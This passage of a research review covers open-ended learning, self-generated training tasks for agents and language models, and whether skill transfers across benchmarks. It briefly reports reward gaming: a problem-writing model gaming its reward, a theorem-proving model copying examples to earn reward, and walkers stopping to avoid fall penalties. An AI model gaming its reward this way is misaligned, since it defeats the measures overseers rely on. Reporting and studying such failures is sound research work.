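| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit was no better than choosing robots at random. But novelty search also failed almost every time once Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls. A robot could then wander off into empty space, where it could keep reaching new spots without learning anything about mazes. Lehman and Stanley conclude that the measure of novelty has to suit the problem.

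The experiment also measured progress poorly. Straight-line distance is misleading in a maze, and someone with a map could have rewarded robots for shortening the walking distance to the goal. Lehman and Stanley would answer that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal in advance. They note that researchers sometimes avoid deception with a carefully graded series of tasks, but designing one takes detailed knowledge of which steps lead to the goal.

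### Novel and learnable

Stanley and his colleagues must want more than novelty, because a robot crossing an empty field keeps reaching new places. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) adds a second requirement. It calls a system open-ended for an observer if the system produces a series of results, such as designs, proofs or ways of playing a game, that are both novel and learnable to that observer.

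Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting result number $T$ after studying the first $t$ results. The series is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later result $T'$ that is harder to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if studying more of the series always makes a later result easier to predict, so that for all $t<t'<T$,

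$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Suppose a system designs aircraft. After studying ten designs, an engineering student predicts the features of the 20th with an error of 0.5 and those of the 40th with an error of 0.8, so the designs are becoming more novel. If studying 30 designs lowers the student's error on the 40th to 0.4, the designs are also learnable. Both properties depend on the observer, since a mouse could not learn from the same designs and an alien with vast knowledge of aviation might find nothing new in them.

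Television static fails the test because the observer soon learns its statistics and then has nothing new to learn. A television that keeps switching arbitrarily between unrelated channels also fails, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at Go, counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its games got better at playing against it. But it could only play Go, so an open-ended system can be extremely narrow. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model is broad but not open-ended, because it learns from a fixed collection of text, and an observer who had learned everything in that collection would find nothing new in the model's output. This argument is weaker for the models of 2026, which also learn from their own attempts at tasks.

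### Opponents that keep pace

In self-play, a program gets its next challenge by playing a game against a copy of itself. The training algorithm strengthens the moves that led to wins, and the improved program then plays a new copy of itself. The opponent is always about equally good, so the program neither wins nor loses all the time, and each result is informative. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero reached superhuman level this way in Go, chess and shogi, starting with only the rules. Leibo and colleagues, who proposed this kind of competition as an answer to the "problem problem", call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum.

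Wang and colleagues think that self-play on a fixed game cannot be enough and that the environment has to change too. However long two programs compete at Go, neither will learn to write poetry or invent mathematics, because the game never requires it.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

Wang and colleagues built POET to generate its own problems. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It starts with one flat course and repeats three steps.

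1. POET makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for example by widening the gaps. It alters only courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It discards a new course if the walker that comes with it scores below 50, which suggests the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. Courses unlike any earlier ones get priority.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
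3. It tries out walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better.

In one POET run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it was moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training and never learned to stand. About half of all attempted swaps produced a replacement. When Wang and colleagues turned swapping off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

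Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on some of the difficult courses that POET had solved. The best of these walkers scored 39.6, far below the 230 that counted as success. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. Training on a series of courses that led gradually from flat ground to the target also failed for the harder courses, even with the same amount of computation as POET. However, the comparison favours POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. Their experiment is good evidence that useful stepping stones are hard to plan, but not that POET can reliably reach a particular goal.

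### Regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are settings that people chose by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a way to do without such limits. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. A designer builds mazes by placing the walls, the start and the goal. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then try to solve each maze. The researchers want to train the protagonist, and the antagonist is there for comparison. If $U(\pi^A)$ and $U(\pi^P)$ are the total rewards, or returns, of the antagonist and the protagonist, then

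$$\text{regret}=U(\pi^A)-U(\pi^P).$$

The designer and the antagonist learn to increase regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. A simpler method would reward the designer whenever the protagonist does badly. The table compares the two methods with made-up returns.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Designer's reward: regret | Designer's reward: minus the protagonist's return |
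| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Maze that only the antagonist does well in | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure does best by building impossible mazes, from which the protagonist learns nothing. If the designer is instead rewarded for regret, impossible and trivial mazes both earn 0, and it does best by building a maze that some agent can solve but the protagonist cannot yet.

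Maximising regret also leads to small increases in difficulty if agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly. Suppose the protagonist gets nothing in either of two mazes, while the antagonist gets 0.9 in a short one and 0.6 in a long one. The short maze has higher regret, so the designer builds it first. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the designer has to build longer ones.

The method's weakness is that it uses the antagonist in place of the best possible agent, which is unavailable. If a maze is solvable but still too hard for both agents, its measured regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze, so the designer gets no reward for building it.

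Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on difficult mazes that people had drawn and the agents had never seen. PAIRED's agents did better than the others but still failed most trials, solving a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained by a purely hostile designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither.

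*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that combines regret with self-play and chooses an opponent and an environment as a pair. Choosing them separately can miss the most useful combination. For example, a driver who is easy to beat on most racetracks may be very hard to beat on one with many sharp turns.

### Billions of tasks in one world

DeepMind used the same approach on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world introduced in 2021. The second version, as Hughes and colleagues describe it, combined different landscapes and games into 25 billion possible tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) trained on these in 2023, prioritizing the tasks it could learn most from. It learned to handle more and more kinds of unfamiliar task, at the first attempt or after a few tries, and adapted to new tasks about as well as people did.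 This was early evidence that generated tasks can make an agent's learning less narrow.

After about a month of training, AdA's gains in new abilities began to level off. Both a larger network and a larger set of tasks helped it generalise further. Hughes and colleagues infer that the world would need to be richer, and the agent more capable, for AdA to keep producing anything new.

### Language models that write their own exercises

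Language models gave this line of research a broader starting point because they can describe tasks in words or code. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set and solve programming exercises, with none written by people. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. For instance, the program might double every number in a list and reverse the order, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output [6, 4, 2].

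The model first proposes a program and an input. Python runs the program to get the correct output, and the system rejects programs that crash or give different results when run again. The model then tries to work out one missing part from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples, and Python checks the answer.

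The model earns a reward for right answers and another for setting useful exercises. If it solves an exercise in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the reward for having set it is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25. Like regret, this rule gives no reward for impossible or trivial tasks, but it needs no second agent. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a later system that comes closer to PAIRED by measuring regret as the difference between a model's results with and without a hint.

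Training with Absolute Zero raised a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Absolute Zero had the higher average because it did fairly well in both subjects, but in mathematics alone it scored 39.1, while the best model trained on human-written mathematics problems scored 45.8. When Zhao and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 instead, training on human-written problems was slightly better overall, with 20.5 against 19.2.

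*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta, 2025) argues that learning without outside material is limited. Somebody alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what real software projects contain. The paper's method therefore has one model create and repair bugs in real projects. The model first damages the code and weakens the tests that would have revealed the damage, and automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. It must then repair the code with the missing tests as its instructions. A failed repair can serve as a new, more complicated bug.

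The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a version trained on human-written bug reports from the same projects. This is a stronger result than Absolute Zero's, partly because both benchmarks use ordinary written reports, which the model had not seen during this training.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to tasks with many steps. One model explores an environment, chooses a task, carries it out and saves the state of the environment at several points. A second model then attempts the task from its description. If it ends in the right state, it gets full reward. If it fails but passes through two of three saved states, it gets two thirds of the reward. This partial credit can let the second model learn even when every attempt fails.

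The table shows success rates on three benchmarks. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, ScienceWorld has simple science tasks, and AppWorld has jobs that involve several simulated apps.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting model | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-made tasks | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
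| Self-made, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Self-made tasks gave most of the benefit of human-made ones, which can take a long time to produce. AppWorld's data took five months. Exploring the apps before proposing tasks also made a large difference. When the model proposing tasks had to work from a description of the apps, and a majority vote among attempts decided the correct result, success on AppWorld was only 29.5%. Combining self-made and human-made tasks gave the best results, although the 200 extra steps of self-play training may account for some of the gain.

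All of these self-made exercises come with an automatic check. They might make a model less narrow, but they give it no practice in deciding what counts as success when nobody has said. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write open-ended tasks about documents, while a frozen copy of the original model wrote a rubric for each task and graded the answers. Scores on eight benchmarks rose by up to 10.4 points, which matched or beat training on about 9,000 human-selected prompts. The quality of the rubrics was the main limit. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also trained the judge, using pairs of answers where the way each was produced indicates which should be better. They found that training the judge was the main reason the model kept improving.

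### Who chooses the possible tasks?

People still decided what kinds of task these systems could generate. POET could change five features of an obstacle course, but it could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, concedes that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Absolute Zero generates only three kinds of exercise, and it excludes programs with random results.

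People also choose what counts as interesting. Lehman and Stanley chose a robot's final position, and removing two walls was enough to make that a bad choice. In the definition that Hughes and colleagues propose, the observer's measure of error determines what is interesting. When Wei and colleagues simply told their model to create bugs, it made trivial changes to single lines. The bugs became more useful after the researchers told the model to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes.

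Defenders reply that choosing a range of tasks takes far less work than writing the tasks. A 10 × 10 grid in which each cell is open or blocked allows $2^{100}$ layouts, or about $10^{30}$, and nobody has to draw them. The range can also be very broad. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as an environment and using language models to rate what is interesting, since the models have learned human opinions on the subject from their training text. Wang and colleagues think the reward should eventually change along with the environment.

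This answers the complaint about labour well. It is less convincing about control, because a system's progress depends more on how it chooses when the range is broader. Hughes and colleagues call steering such a system an open problem and warn that one free to explore all of mathematics could get lost in obscure theorems. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that programs that invent theorems do tend to produce artificially complicated ones.

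*CompassPlay* (2026) steers its system by rewarding an invented task if training on it would change the model in much the same way as training on a reference set. This gave better average results than Absolute Zero in coding and mathematics. In theorem proving, though, the model could earn the reward by copying the examples it had seen. The researchers reduced the copying with an extra reward for novelty.

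### Cycles and plateaus

Self-play can also cycle without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Each new version beats the one before, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. Lehman and Stanley describe this problem in earlier work on competing populations. They add that two sides may settle at a mediocre level, or that one may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it.

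Language models have similar trouble. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes question-writing models that return to the same kinds of question in later rounds, or write questions that look different but exercise the same skill. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the variety of invented problems stopped growing early in training, at about the point where earlier work had found the solver's progress levelled off. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that several methods stall or get worse over many rounds, and cites work that attributes this to a problem-writing model gaming its reward.

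*SQL-Zero* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, shows how small the later gains can be. Over three rounds, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7, 45.3 and 44.0, and one with 7 billion scored 57.4, 58.0 and 58.4. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The usual remedy for cycling is memory. Novelty search keeps an archive of past behaviours so that it does not keep rediscovering them, and MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that has to do well against all its earlier versions cannot succeed by always playing rock.

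Overcoming plateaus may take more than that. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the model a third role, as a guide that scores each invented theorem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to theorems the model has not yet managed to prove. In fewer than 80 rounds, this method passed the expected plateau of their best ordinary reinforcement learning method. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more problems than one with 671 billion could solve in four attempts at each.

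This is the best evidence that plateaus are avoidable. But the guide directs the model towards target theorems that the researchers supplied, so the system devised its own route to goals it did not choose. Chen and Li prove that, in an idealised model of mathematics, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially without such targets if the theorems are well connected to one another. This does not guarantee that a real system will keep improving.

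### What human text contributes

The broadest agents so far are language models, which learned from human text and then from tasks that people mostly chose. AdA trained on billions of generated tasks, but its abilities were limited to XLand. The systems that write their own exercises all started from language models. Zhao and colleagues gave Absolute Zero just one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the model already knew how to program. More capable starting models also benefited more, with gains of 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The evidence so far does not support the claim that broad ability requires a system to invent its own problems.

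Hughes and colleagues accept much of this. They think that human text supplies the general knowledge and the sense of what people find interesting that earlier open-ended systems lacked. But they expect high-quality text to run out, and they point out that it seldom records how people made discoveries, including the failed attempts. A model that reads only the results may not learn how to get them. Hughes and colleagues want the model to work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them and learning from what it finds. Zhao and colleagues add that a system more intelligent than people may learn little from tasks that people write.

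That argument is plausible, but experiments like Absolute Zero and Explorer-Zero do not test it well because they measure success on benchmarks that people wrote. A system that had started to solve worthwhile problems of its own would get no credit for doing so.

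## Does skill at one specified task carry over to others?

Whether the training tasks that laboratories buy can together produce general ability depends on how much practice on one task improves performance on others. Researchers have studied this by looking for patterns in benchmark scores across many models, and by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

### One factor or several

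Imagine a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that score well in one column also score well in the rest, a single hidden quantity might account for most of the table. Factor analysis searches for such quantities, called factors. In its simplest form, with all benchmarks on a common scale, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

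where $f_i$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that benchmark. Two benchmarks with $\lambda$ values of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

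Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both methods to a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Among the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance.

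Four of the twelve were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, such as banking procedures. Zhu wanted to know whether they measure something that the academic tests miss. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random numbers in a table of the same size would produce. The first factor was the only one that met this test, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

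Zhu then predicted each configuration's score on one economic benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, while the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted scores better than the average did for seven of the eight other benchmarks.

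Earlier studies that Zhu cites disagree about the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies decide which factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues partly relied on an old rule that keeps any factor accounting for more variance than a single benchmark. With 44 benchmarks and only 60 models, many factors would pass even if the scores were random.

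Creativity shows the same pattern. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models in six areas, including storytelling, humour and science, and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. On five tasks that people also did, creative ability was more uniform across tasks in the models than in the people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the single factor as its starting point and puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark. A standard formula for such a curve is

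$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with $D=150$ and $a=0.1$, a model at 130 would score about 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 174 would score about 92%. The numbers have no meaning by themselves. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

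Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year.

Epoch AI justifies the single scale by pointing out that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different ones. But Epoch AI warns that data spanning a long period inflate such correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

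### Twelve skills that never help one another

A strong general factor seems to suggest that models have one underlying ability, and that improving it improves everything. But the same pattern can arise with no transfer at all. Suppose that developers train twelve skills separately, and that practice on one does nothing for the other eleven. Some developers have more money, data and computing power, so their models get more training in every skill. Each score is then the sum of a shared part, the developer's overall effort $e_i$, and a part specific to the skill:

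$$x_{ij} = e_i + s_{ij}.$$

Let effort have a variance of 4 and the specific parts a variance of 1 each, all independent of one another. The correlation between any two skills is the shared variance divided by the total,

$$\frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8,$$

and the first principal component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + 11 \times 0.8}{12} \approx 82\%.$$

Both numbers are close to Zhu's 0.79 and 79.4%, even though every skill in the example had to be trained separately, as if Sutskever's student had spent 10,000 hours on each of twelve subjects. This could also explain why models look more uniform than people. Someone who spends ten years on poetry has less time for engineering, whereas a developer with enough money can buy more training in both.

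The example gives each of the other eleven components 1.7% of the variance, but the second component in Zhu's data has about 7.6%. So real benchmarks have more in common within groups than those in the example, which fits Zhu's finding that three factors predict better than one average.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same two possibilities as a "deep" world, with one underlying ability, and a "contingent" world, in which developers do unrelated work on each ability because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The post's evidence for the contingent world is a weak second component in the scores, which separates models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics from the rest. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and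 this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this only slight evidence, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Zhu's adjustment for release date partly separates the two explanations. Newer models are usually built with more resources of every kind, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis on the rest. In a three-factor version, the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

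So the general factor is more than a record of progress over time. But models released in the same month can still differ widely in the effort behind them. If release date explained half of the variance in effort in the example above, removing it would leave a variance of 2 for effort and 1 for each skill. The correlations would fall to 0.67 and the first component's share to 69%, still without any transfer. A general factor that remains after adjusting for release date is therefore compatible with either transfer or differences in effort. Zhu also had training computation figures for 58 models, and adjusting for these did not reduce the factor further. However, the amount of computation does not measure how many kinds of task a developer trained on.

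### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct test is to train a model on one subject and measure its performance on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

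The training method mattered. When Huan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same kind of problems, it also got better at mathematics and science. But its programming score fell to 21.9%, and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly found that training on mathematics with reinforcement learning produced a better balance of skills than training by imitation, but only limited gains outside mathematics.

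In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-14B, along with Google's Gemma 3 12B, on mathematics problems from the same collection. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning in the two studies.

| Test | Qwen3-14B (2025) | Qwen3-14B (2026) | Gemma 3 12B (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
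| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen's programming and science scores improved in both studies, so some transfer is real, but the planning scores show that transfer is easy to overestimate. Qwen finished at about 66% in both studies, but its gain was 55 points in one and 12 in the other, because the two teams got very different scores for the same starting model. A model fresh from pre-training often fails to answer in the format a test requires, so it scores poorly regardless of its ability. Reinforcement learning in any subject can teach it to use the required format.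 This probably also explains much of the improvement on CoQA, since training on mathematics is unlikely to improve reading comprehension.

Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Gemma gained only 2.5 points on the AIME problems, so it had learned little mathematics that could transfer. Some of its other scores rose and others fell, sometimes in the opposite direction from Qwen's. On a test of software tool use, for example, Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6% while Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

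### Which subjects benefit

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems each. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table gives the change in each test score in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
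| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training the model on knights-and-knaves problems improved its mathematics nearly as much as training it on mathematics did. These problems probably didn't teach it algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning in any subject helped it use what it knew. Its performance on logic and puzzles, which were probably rarer in its pre-training text, improved substantially only when it was trained on them directly.

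The science column is another reason for caution. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, but the model started at around 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. Much of its improvement must have come from learning to give a valid answer, with little or no change in its knowledge of science.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also provide evidence for the role of pre-training. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects, one subject at a time. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved little at logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables unless they were trained on those tasks. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other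 subjects helped mostly with the easier tests.

The same team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six subjects. It scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Three comparable models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. In an earlier comparison, training on a mixture of subjects had worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. Adding subjects therefore widened the model's range with little loss in the subjects it already had, but the new subjects had to be included in the training.

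Transfer is also uneven between tasks with a checkable answer and tasks without one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training with a verifier soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever the requests were about. If this holds more widely, laboratories have the least need for precise specifications in areas like mathematics and programming, where tasks are easiest to specify.

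Studies disagree about which subject is best to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for twelve pairings of a training subject with a different test subject. In nine of them, the minimum was higher than for the untrained model. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, raising the minimum by up to 25.9 points, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiment it was the least useful for science. Training on database queries lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points.

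### Experiments that found little or no transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others, but results varied widely between models. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coding model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points both in programming and elsewhere.

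These models differed in many ways besides their training subject, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, one on programming and one on a range of other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. None of the copies improved significantly outside its own area. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered other scores by 1.8. It did help with programming, but not with law, finance or medicine. When they repeated the mathematics training with Llama 3.2 3B, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so the result depends on the model.

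The choice of starting model may explain much of the conflict with the more positive studies. Huan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues started from models fresh from pre-training, which could improve easily by learning to answer properly. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions and reason at length, so practice in one subject had less room to improve their performance in others. The models that laboratories train today are closer to the second kind, so the smaller estimates probably better predict how much another batch of specialised tasks will help in other subjects.

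Agents that act over many steps show losses too. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated settings: a web shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In preliminary runs, performance in unseen settings fell as performance in the training setting rose. Sokoban prepared the agent for the laboratory better than the household did, although household tasks look much more like laboratory work, so resemblance to the new setting was not the most important factor. The researchers think that training preserves other abilities better when the setting has more information to sift and requires longer plans. Four settings are too few to establish this, but adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations consistently reduced the losses.

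Training can also teach habits that hurt performance on other tasks. In *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual tasks and games, training on a broad category of tasks tended to help with other categories, while training on a narrow one could hurt. In games with many turns, the model improved mostly at the game it had practised. An agent trained to cross a frozen lake got worse at the number game 2048, apparently because it had learned to look only at its immediate surroundings.

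### Changing which strategies a model uses

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for both the gains and the losses on other tasks. A pre-trained model can attempt a problem in several ways, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more common. Performance on other tasks improves if they need the same strategies and declines if they need strategies that have become rare.

To check this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 attempts by the untrained Qwen model with 16 by the mathematics-trained one on each of 240 questions. The untrained model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. In one programming problem, the untrained model used three strategies, while the trained model used the best-known of them, a binary search, in all 16 attempts. However, 12.7% of the trained model's attempts followed a strategy that did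 not appear in the untrained model's 16. Some of these strategies may be new, but others may have been too rare to appear in so few attempts.

A loss of variety can make a model more reliable but less versatile. On the AIME 2024 problems, training raised the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 90% of them and the trained one 83.3%. On BoxNet, a task the untrained model rarely managed, training instead raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

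### Broad range, uncertain cause

The leading models do well on benchmarks as different as physics problems, long documents and banking procedures, contrary to the critics' prediction that fixing tasks and scores in advance would produce narrow agents. But the experiments give little evidence that practice on one task broadly improves performance on others. Transfer is strongest between related subjects and in areas that pre-training already covered, and models usually need separate practice on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. The breadth of current models could therefore come mainly from human text, from the large number of tasks that laboratories train on, or from a general ability that grows with scale.

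The published experiments do not show which of these is correct. They used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly trained them on one subject at a time, while leading laboratories train much larger models on many subjects together. Transfer may be stronger at that scale. A laboratory could find out by excluding an entire category of task from training and then testing the model on it. Outsiders can only look for a benchmark unlike anything in the training data, and Epoch AI points out that they do not know what those data contain. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test at its launch, apart from the problems with its harness.

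## How agents perform when the task is loosely specified

A model can have a broad range of skills and still depend on people to tell it what the job is and when it is done. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested this by giving leading models tasks that its staff do regularly and grading the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met about two thirds of the requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

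### The work of a new employee

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

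Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met an average of 65% of the items on the rubric Epoch uses for people. Epoch would hand over a task completely only at 100%, and would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier items, so 65% does not mean they were two thirds of the way to automation. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could carry out.

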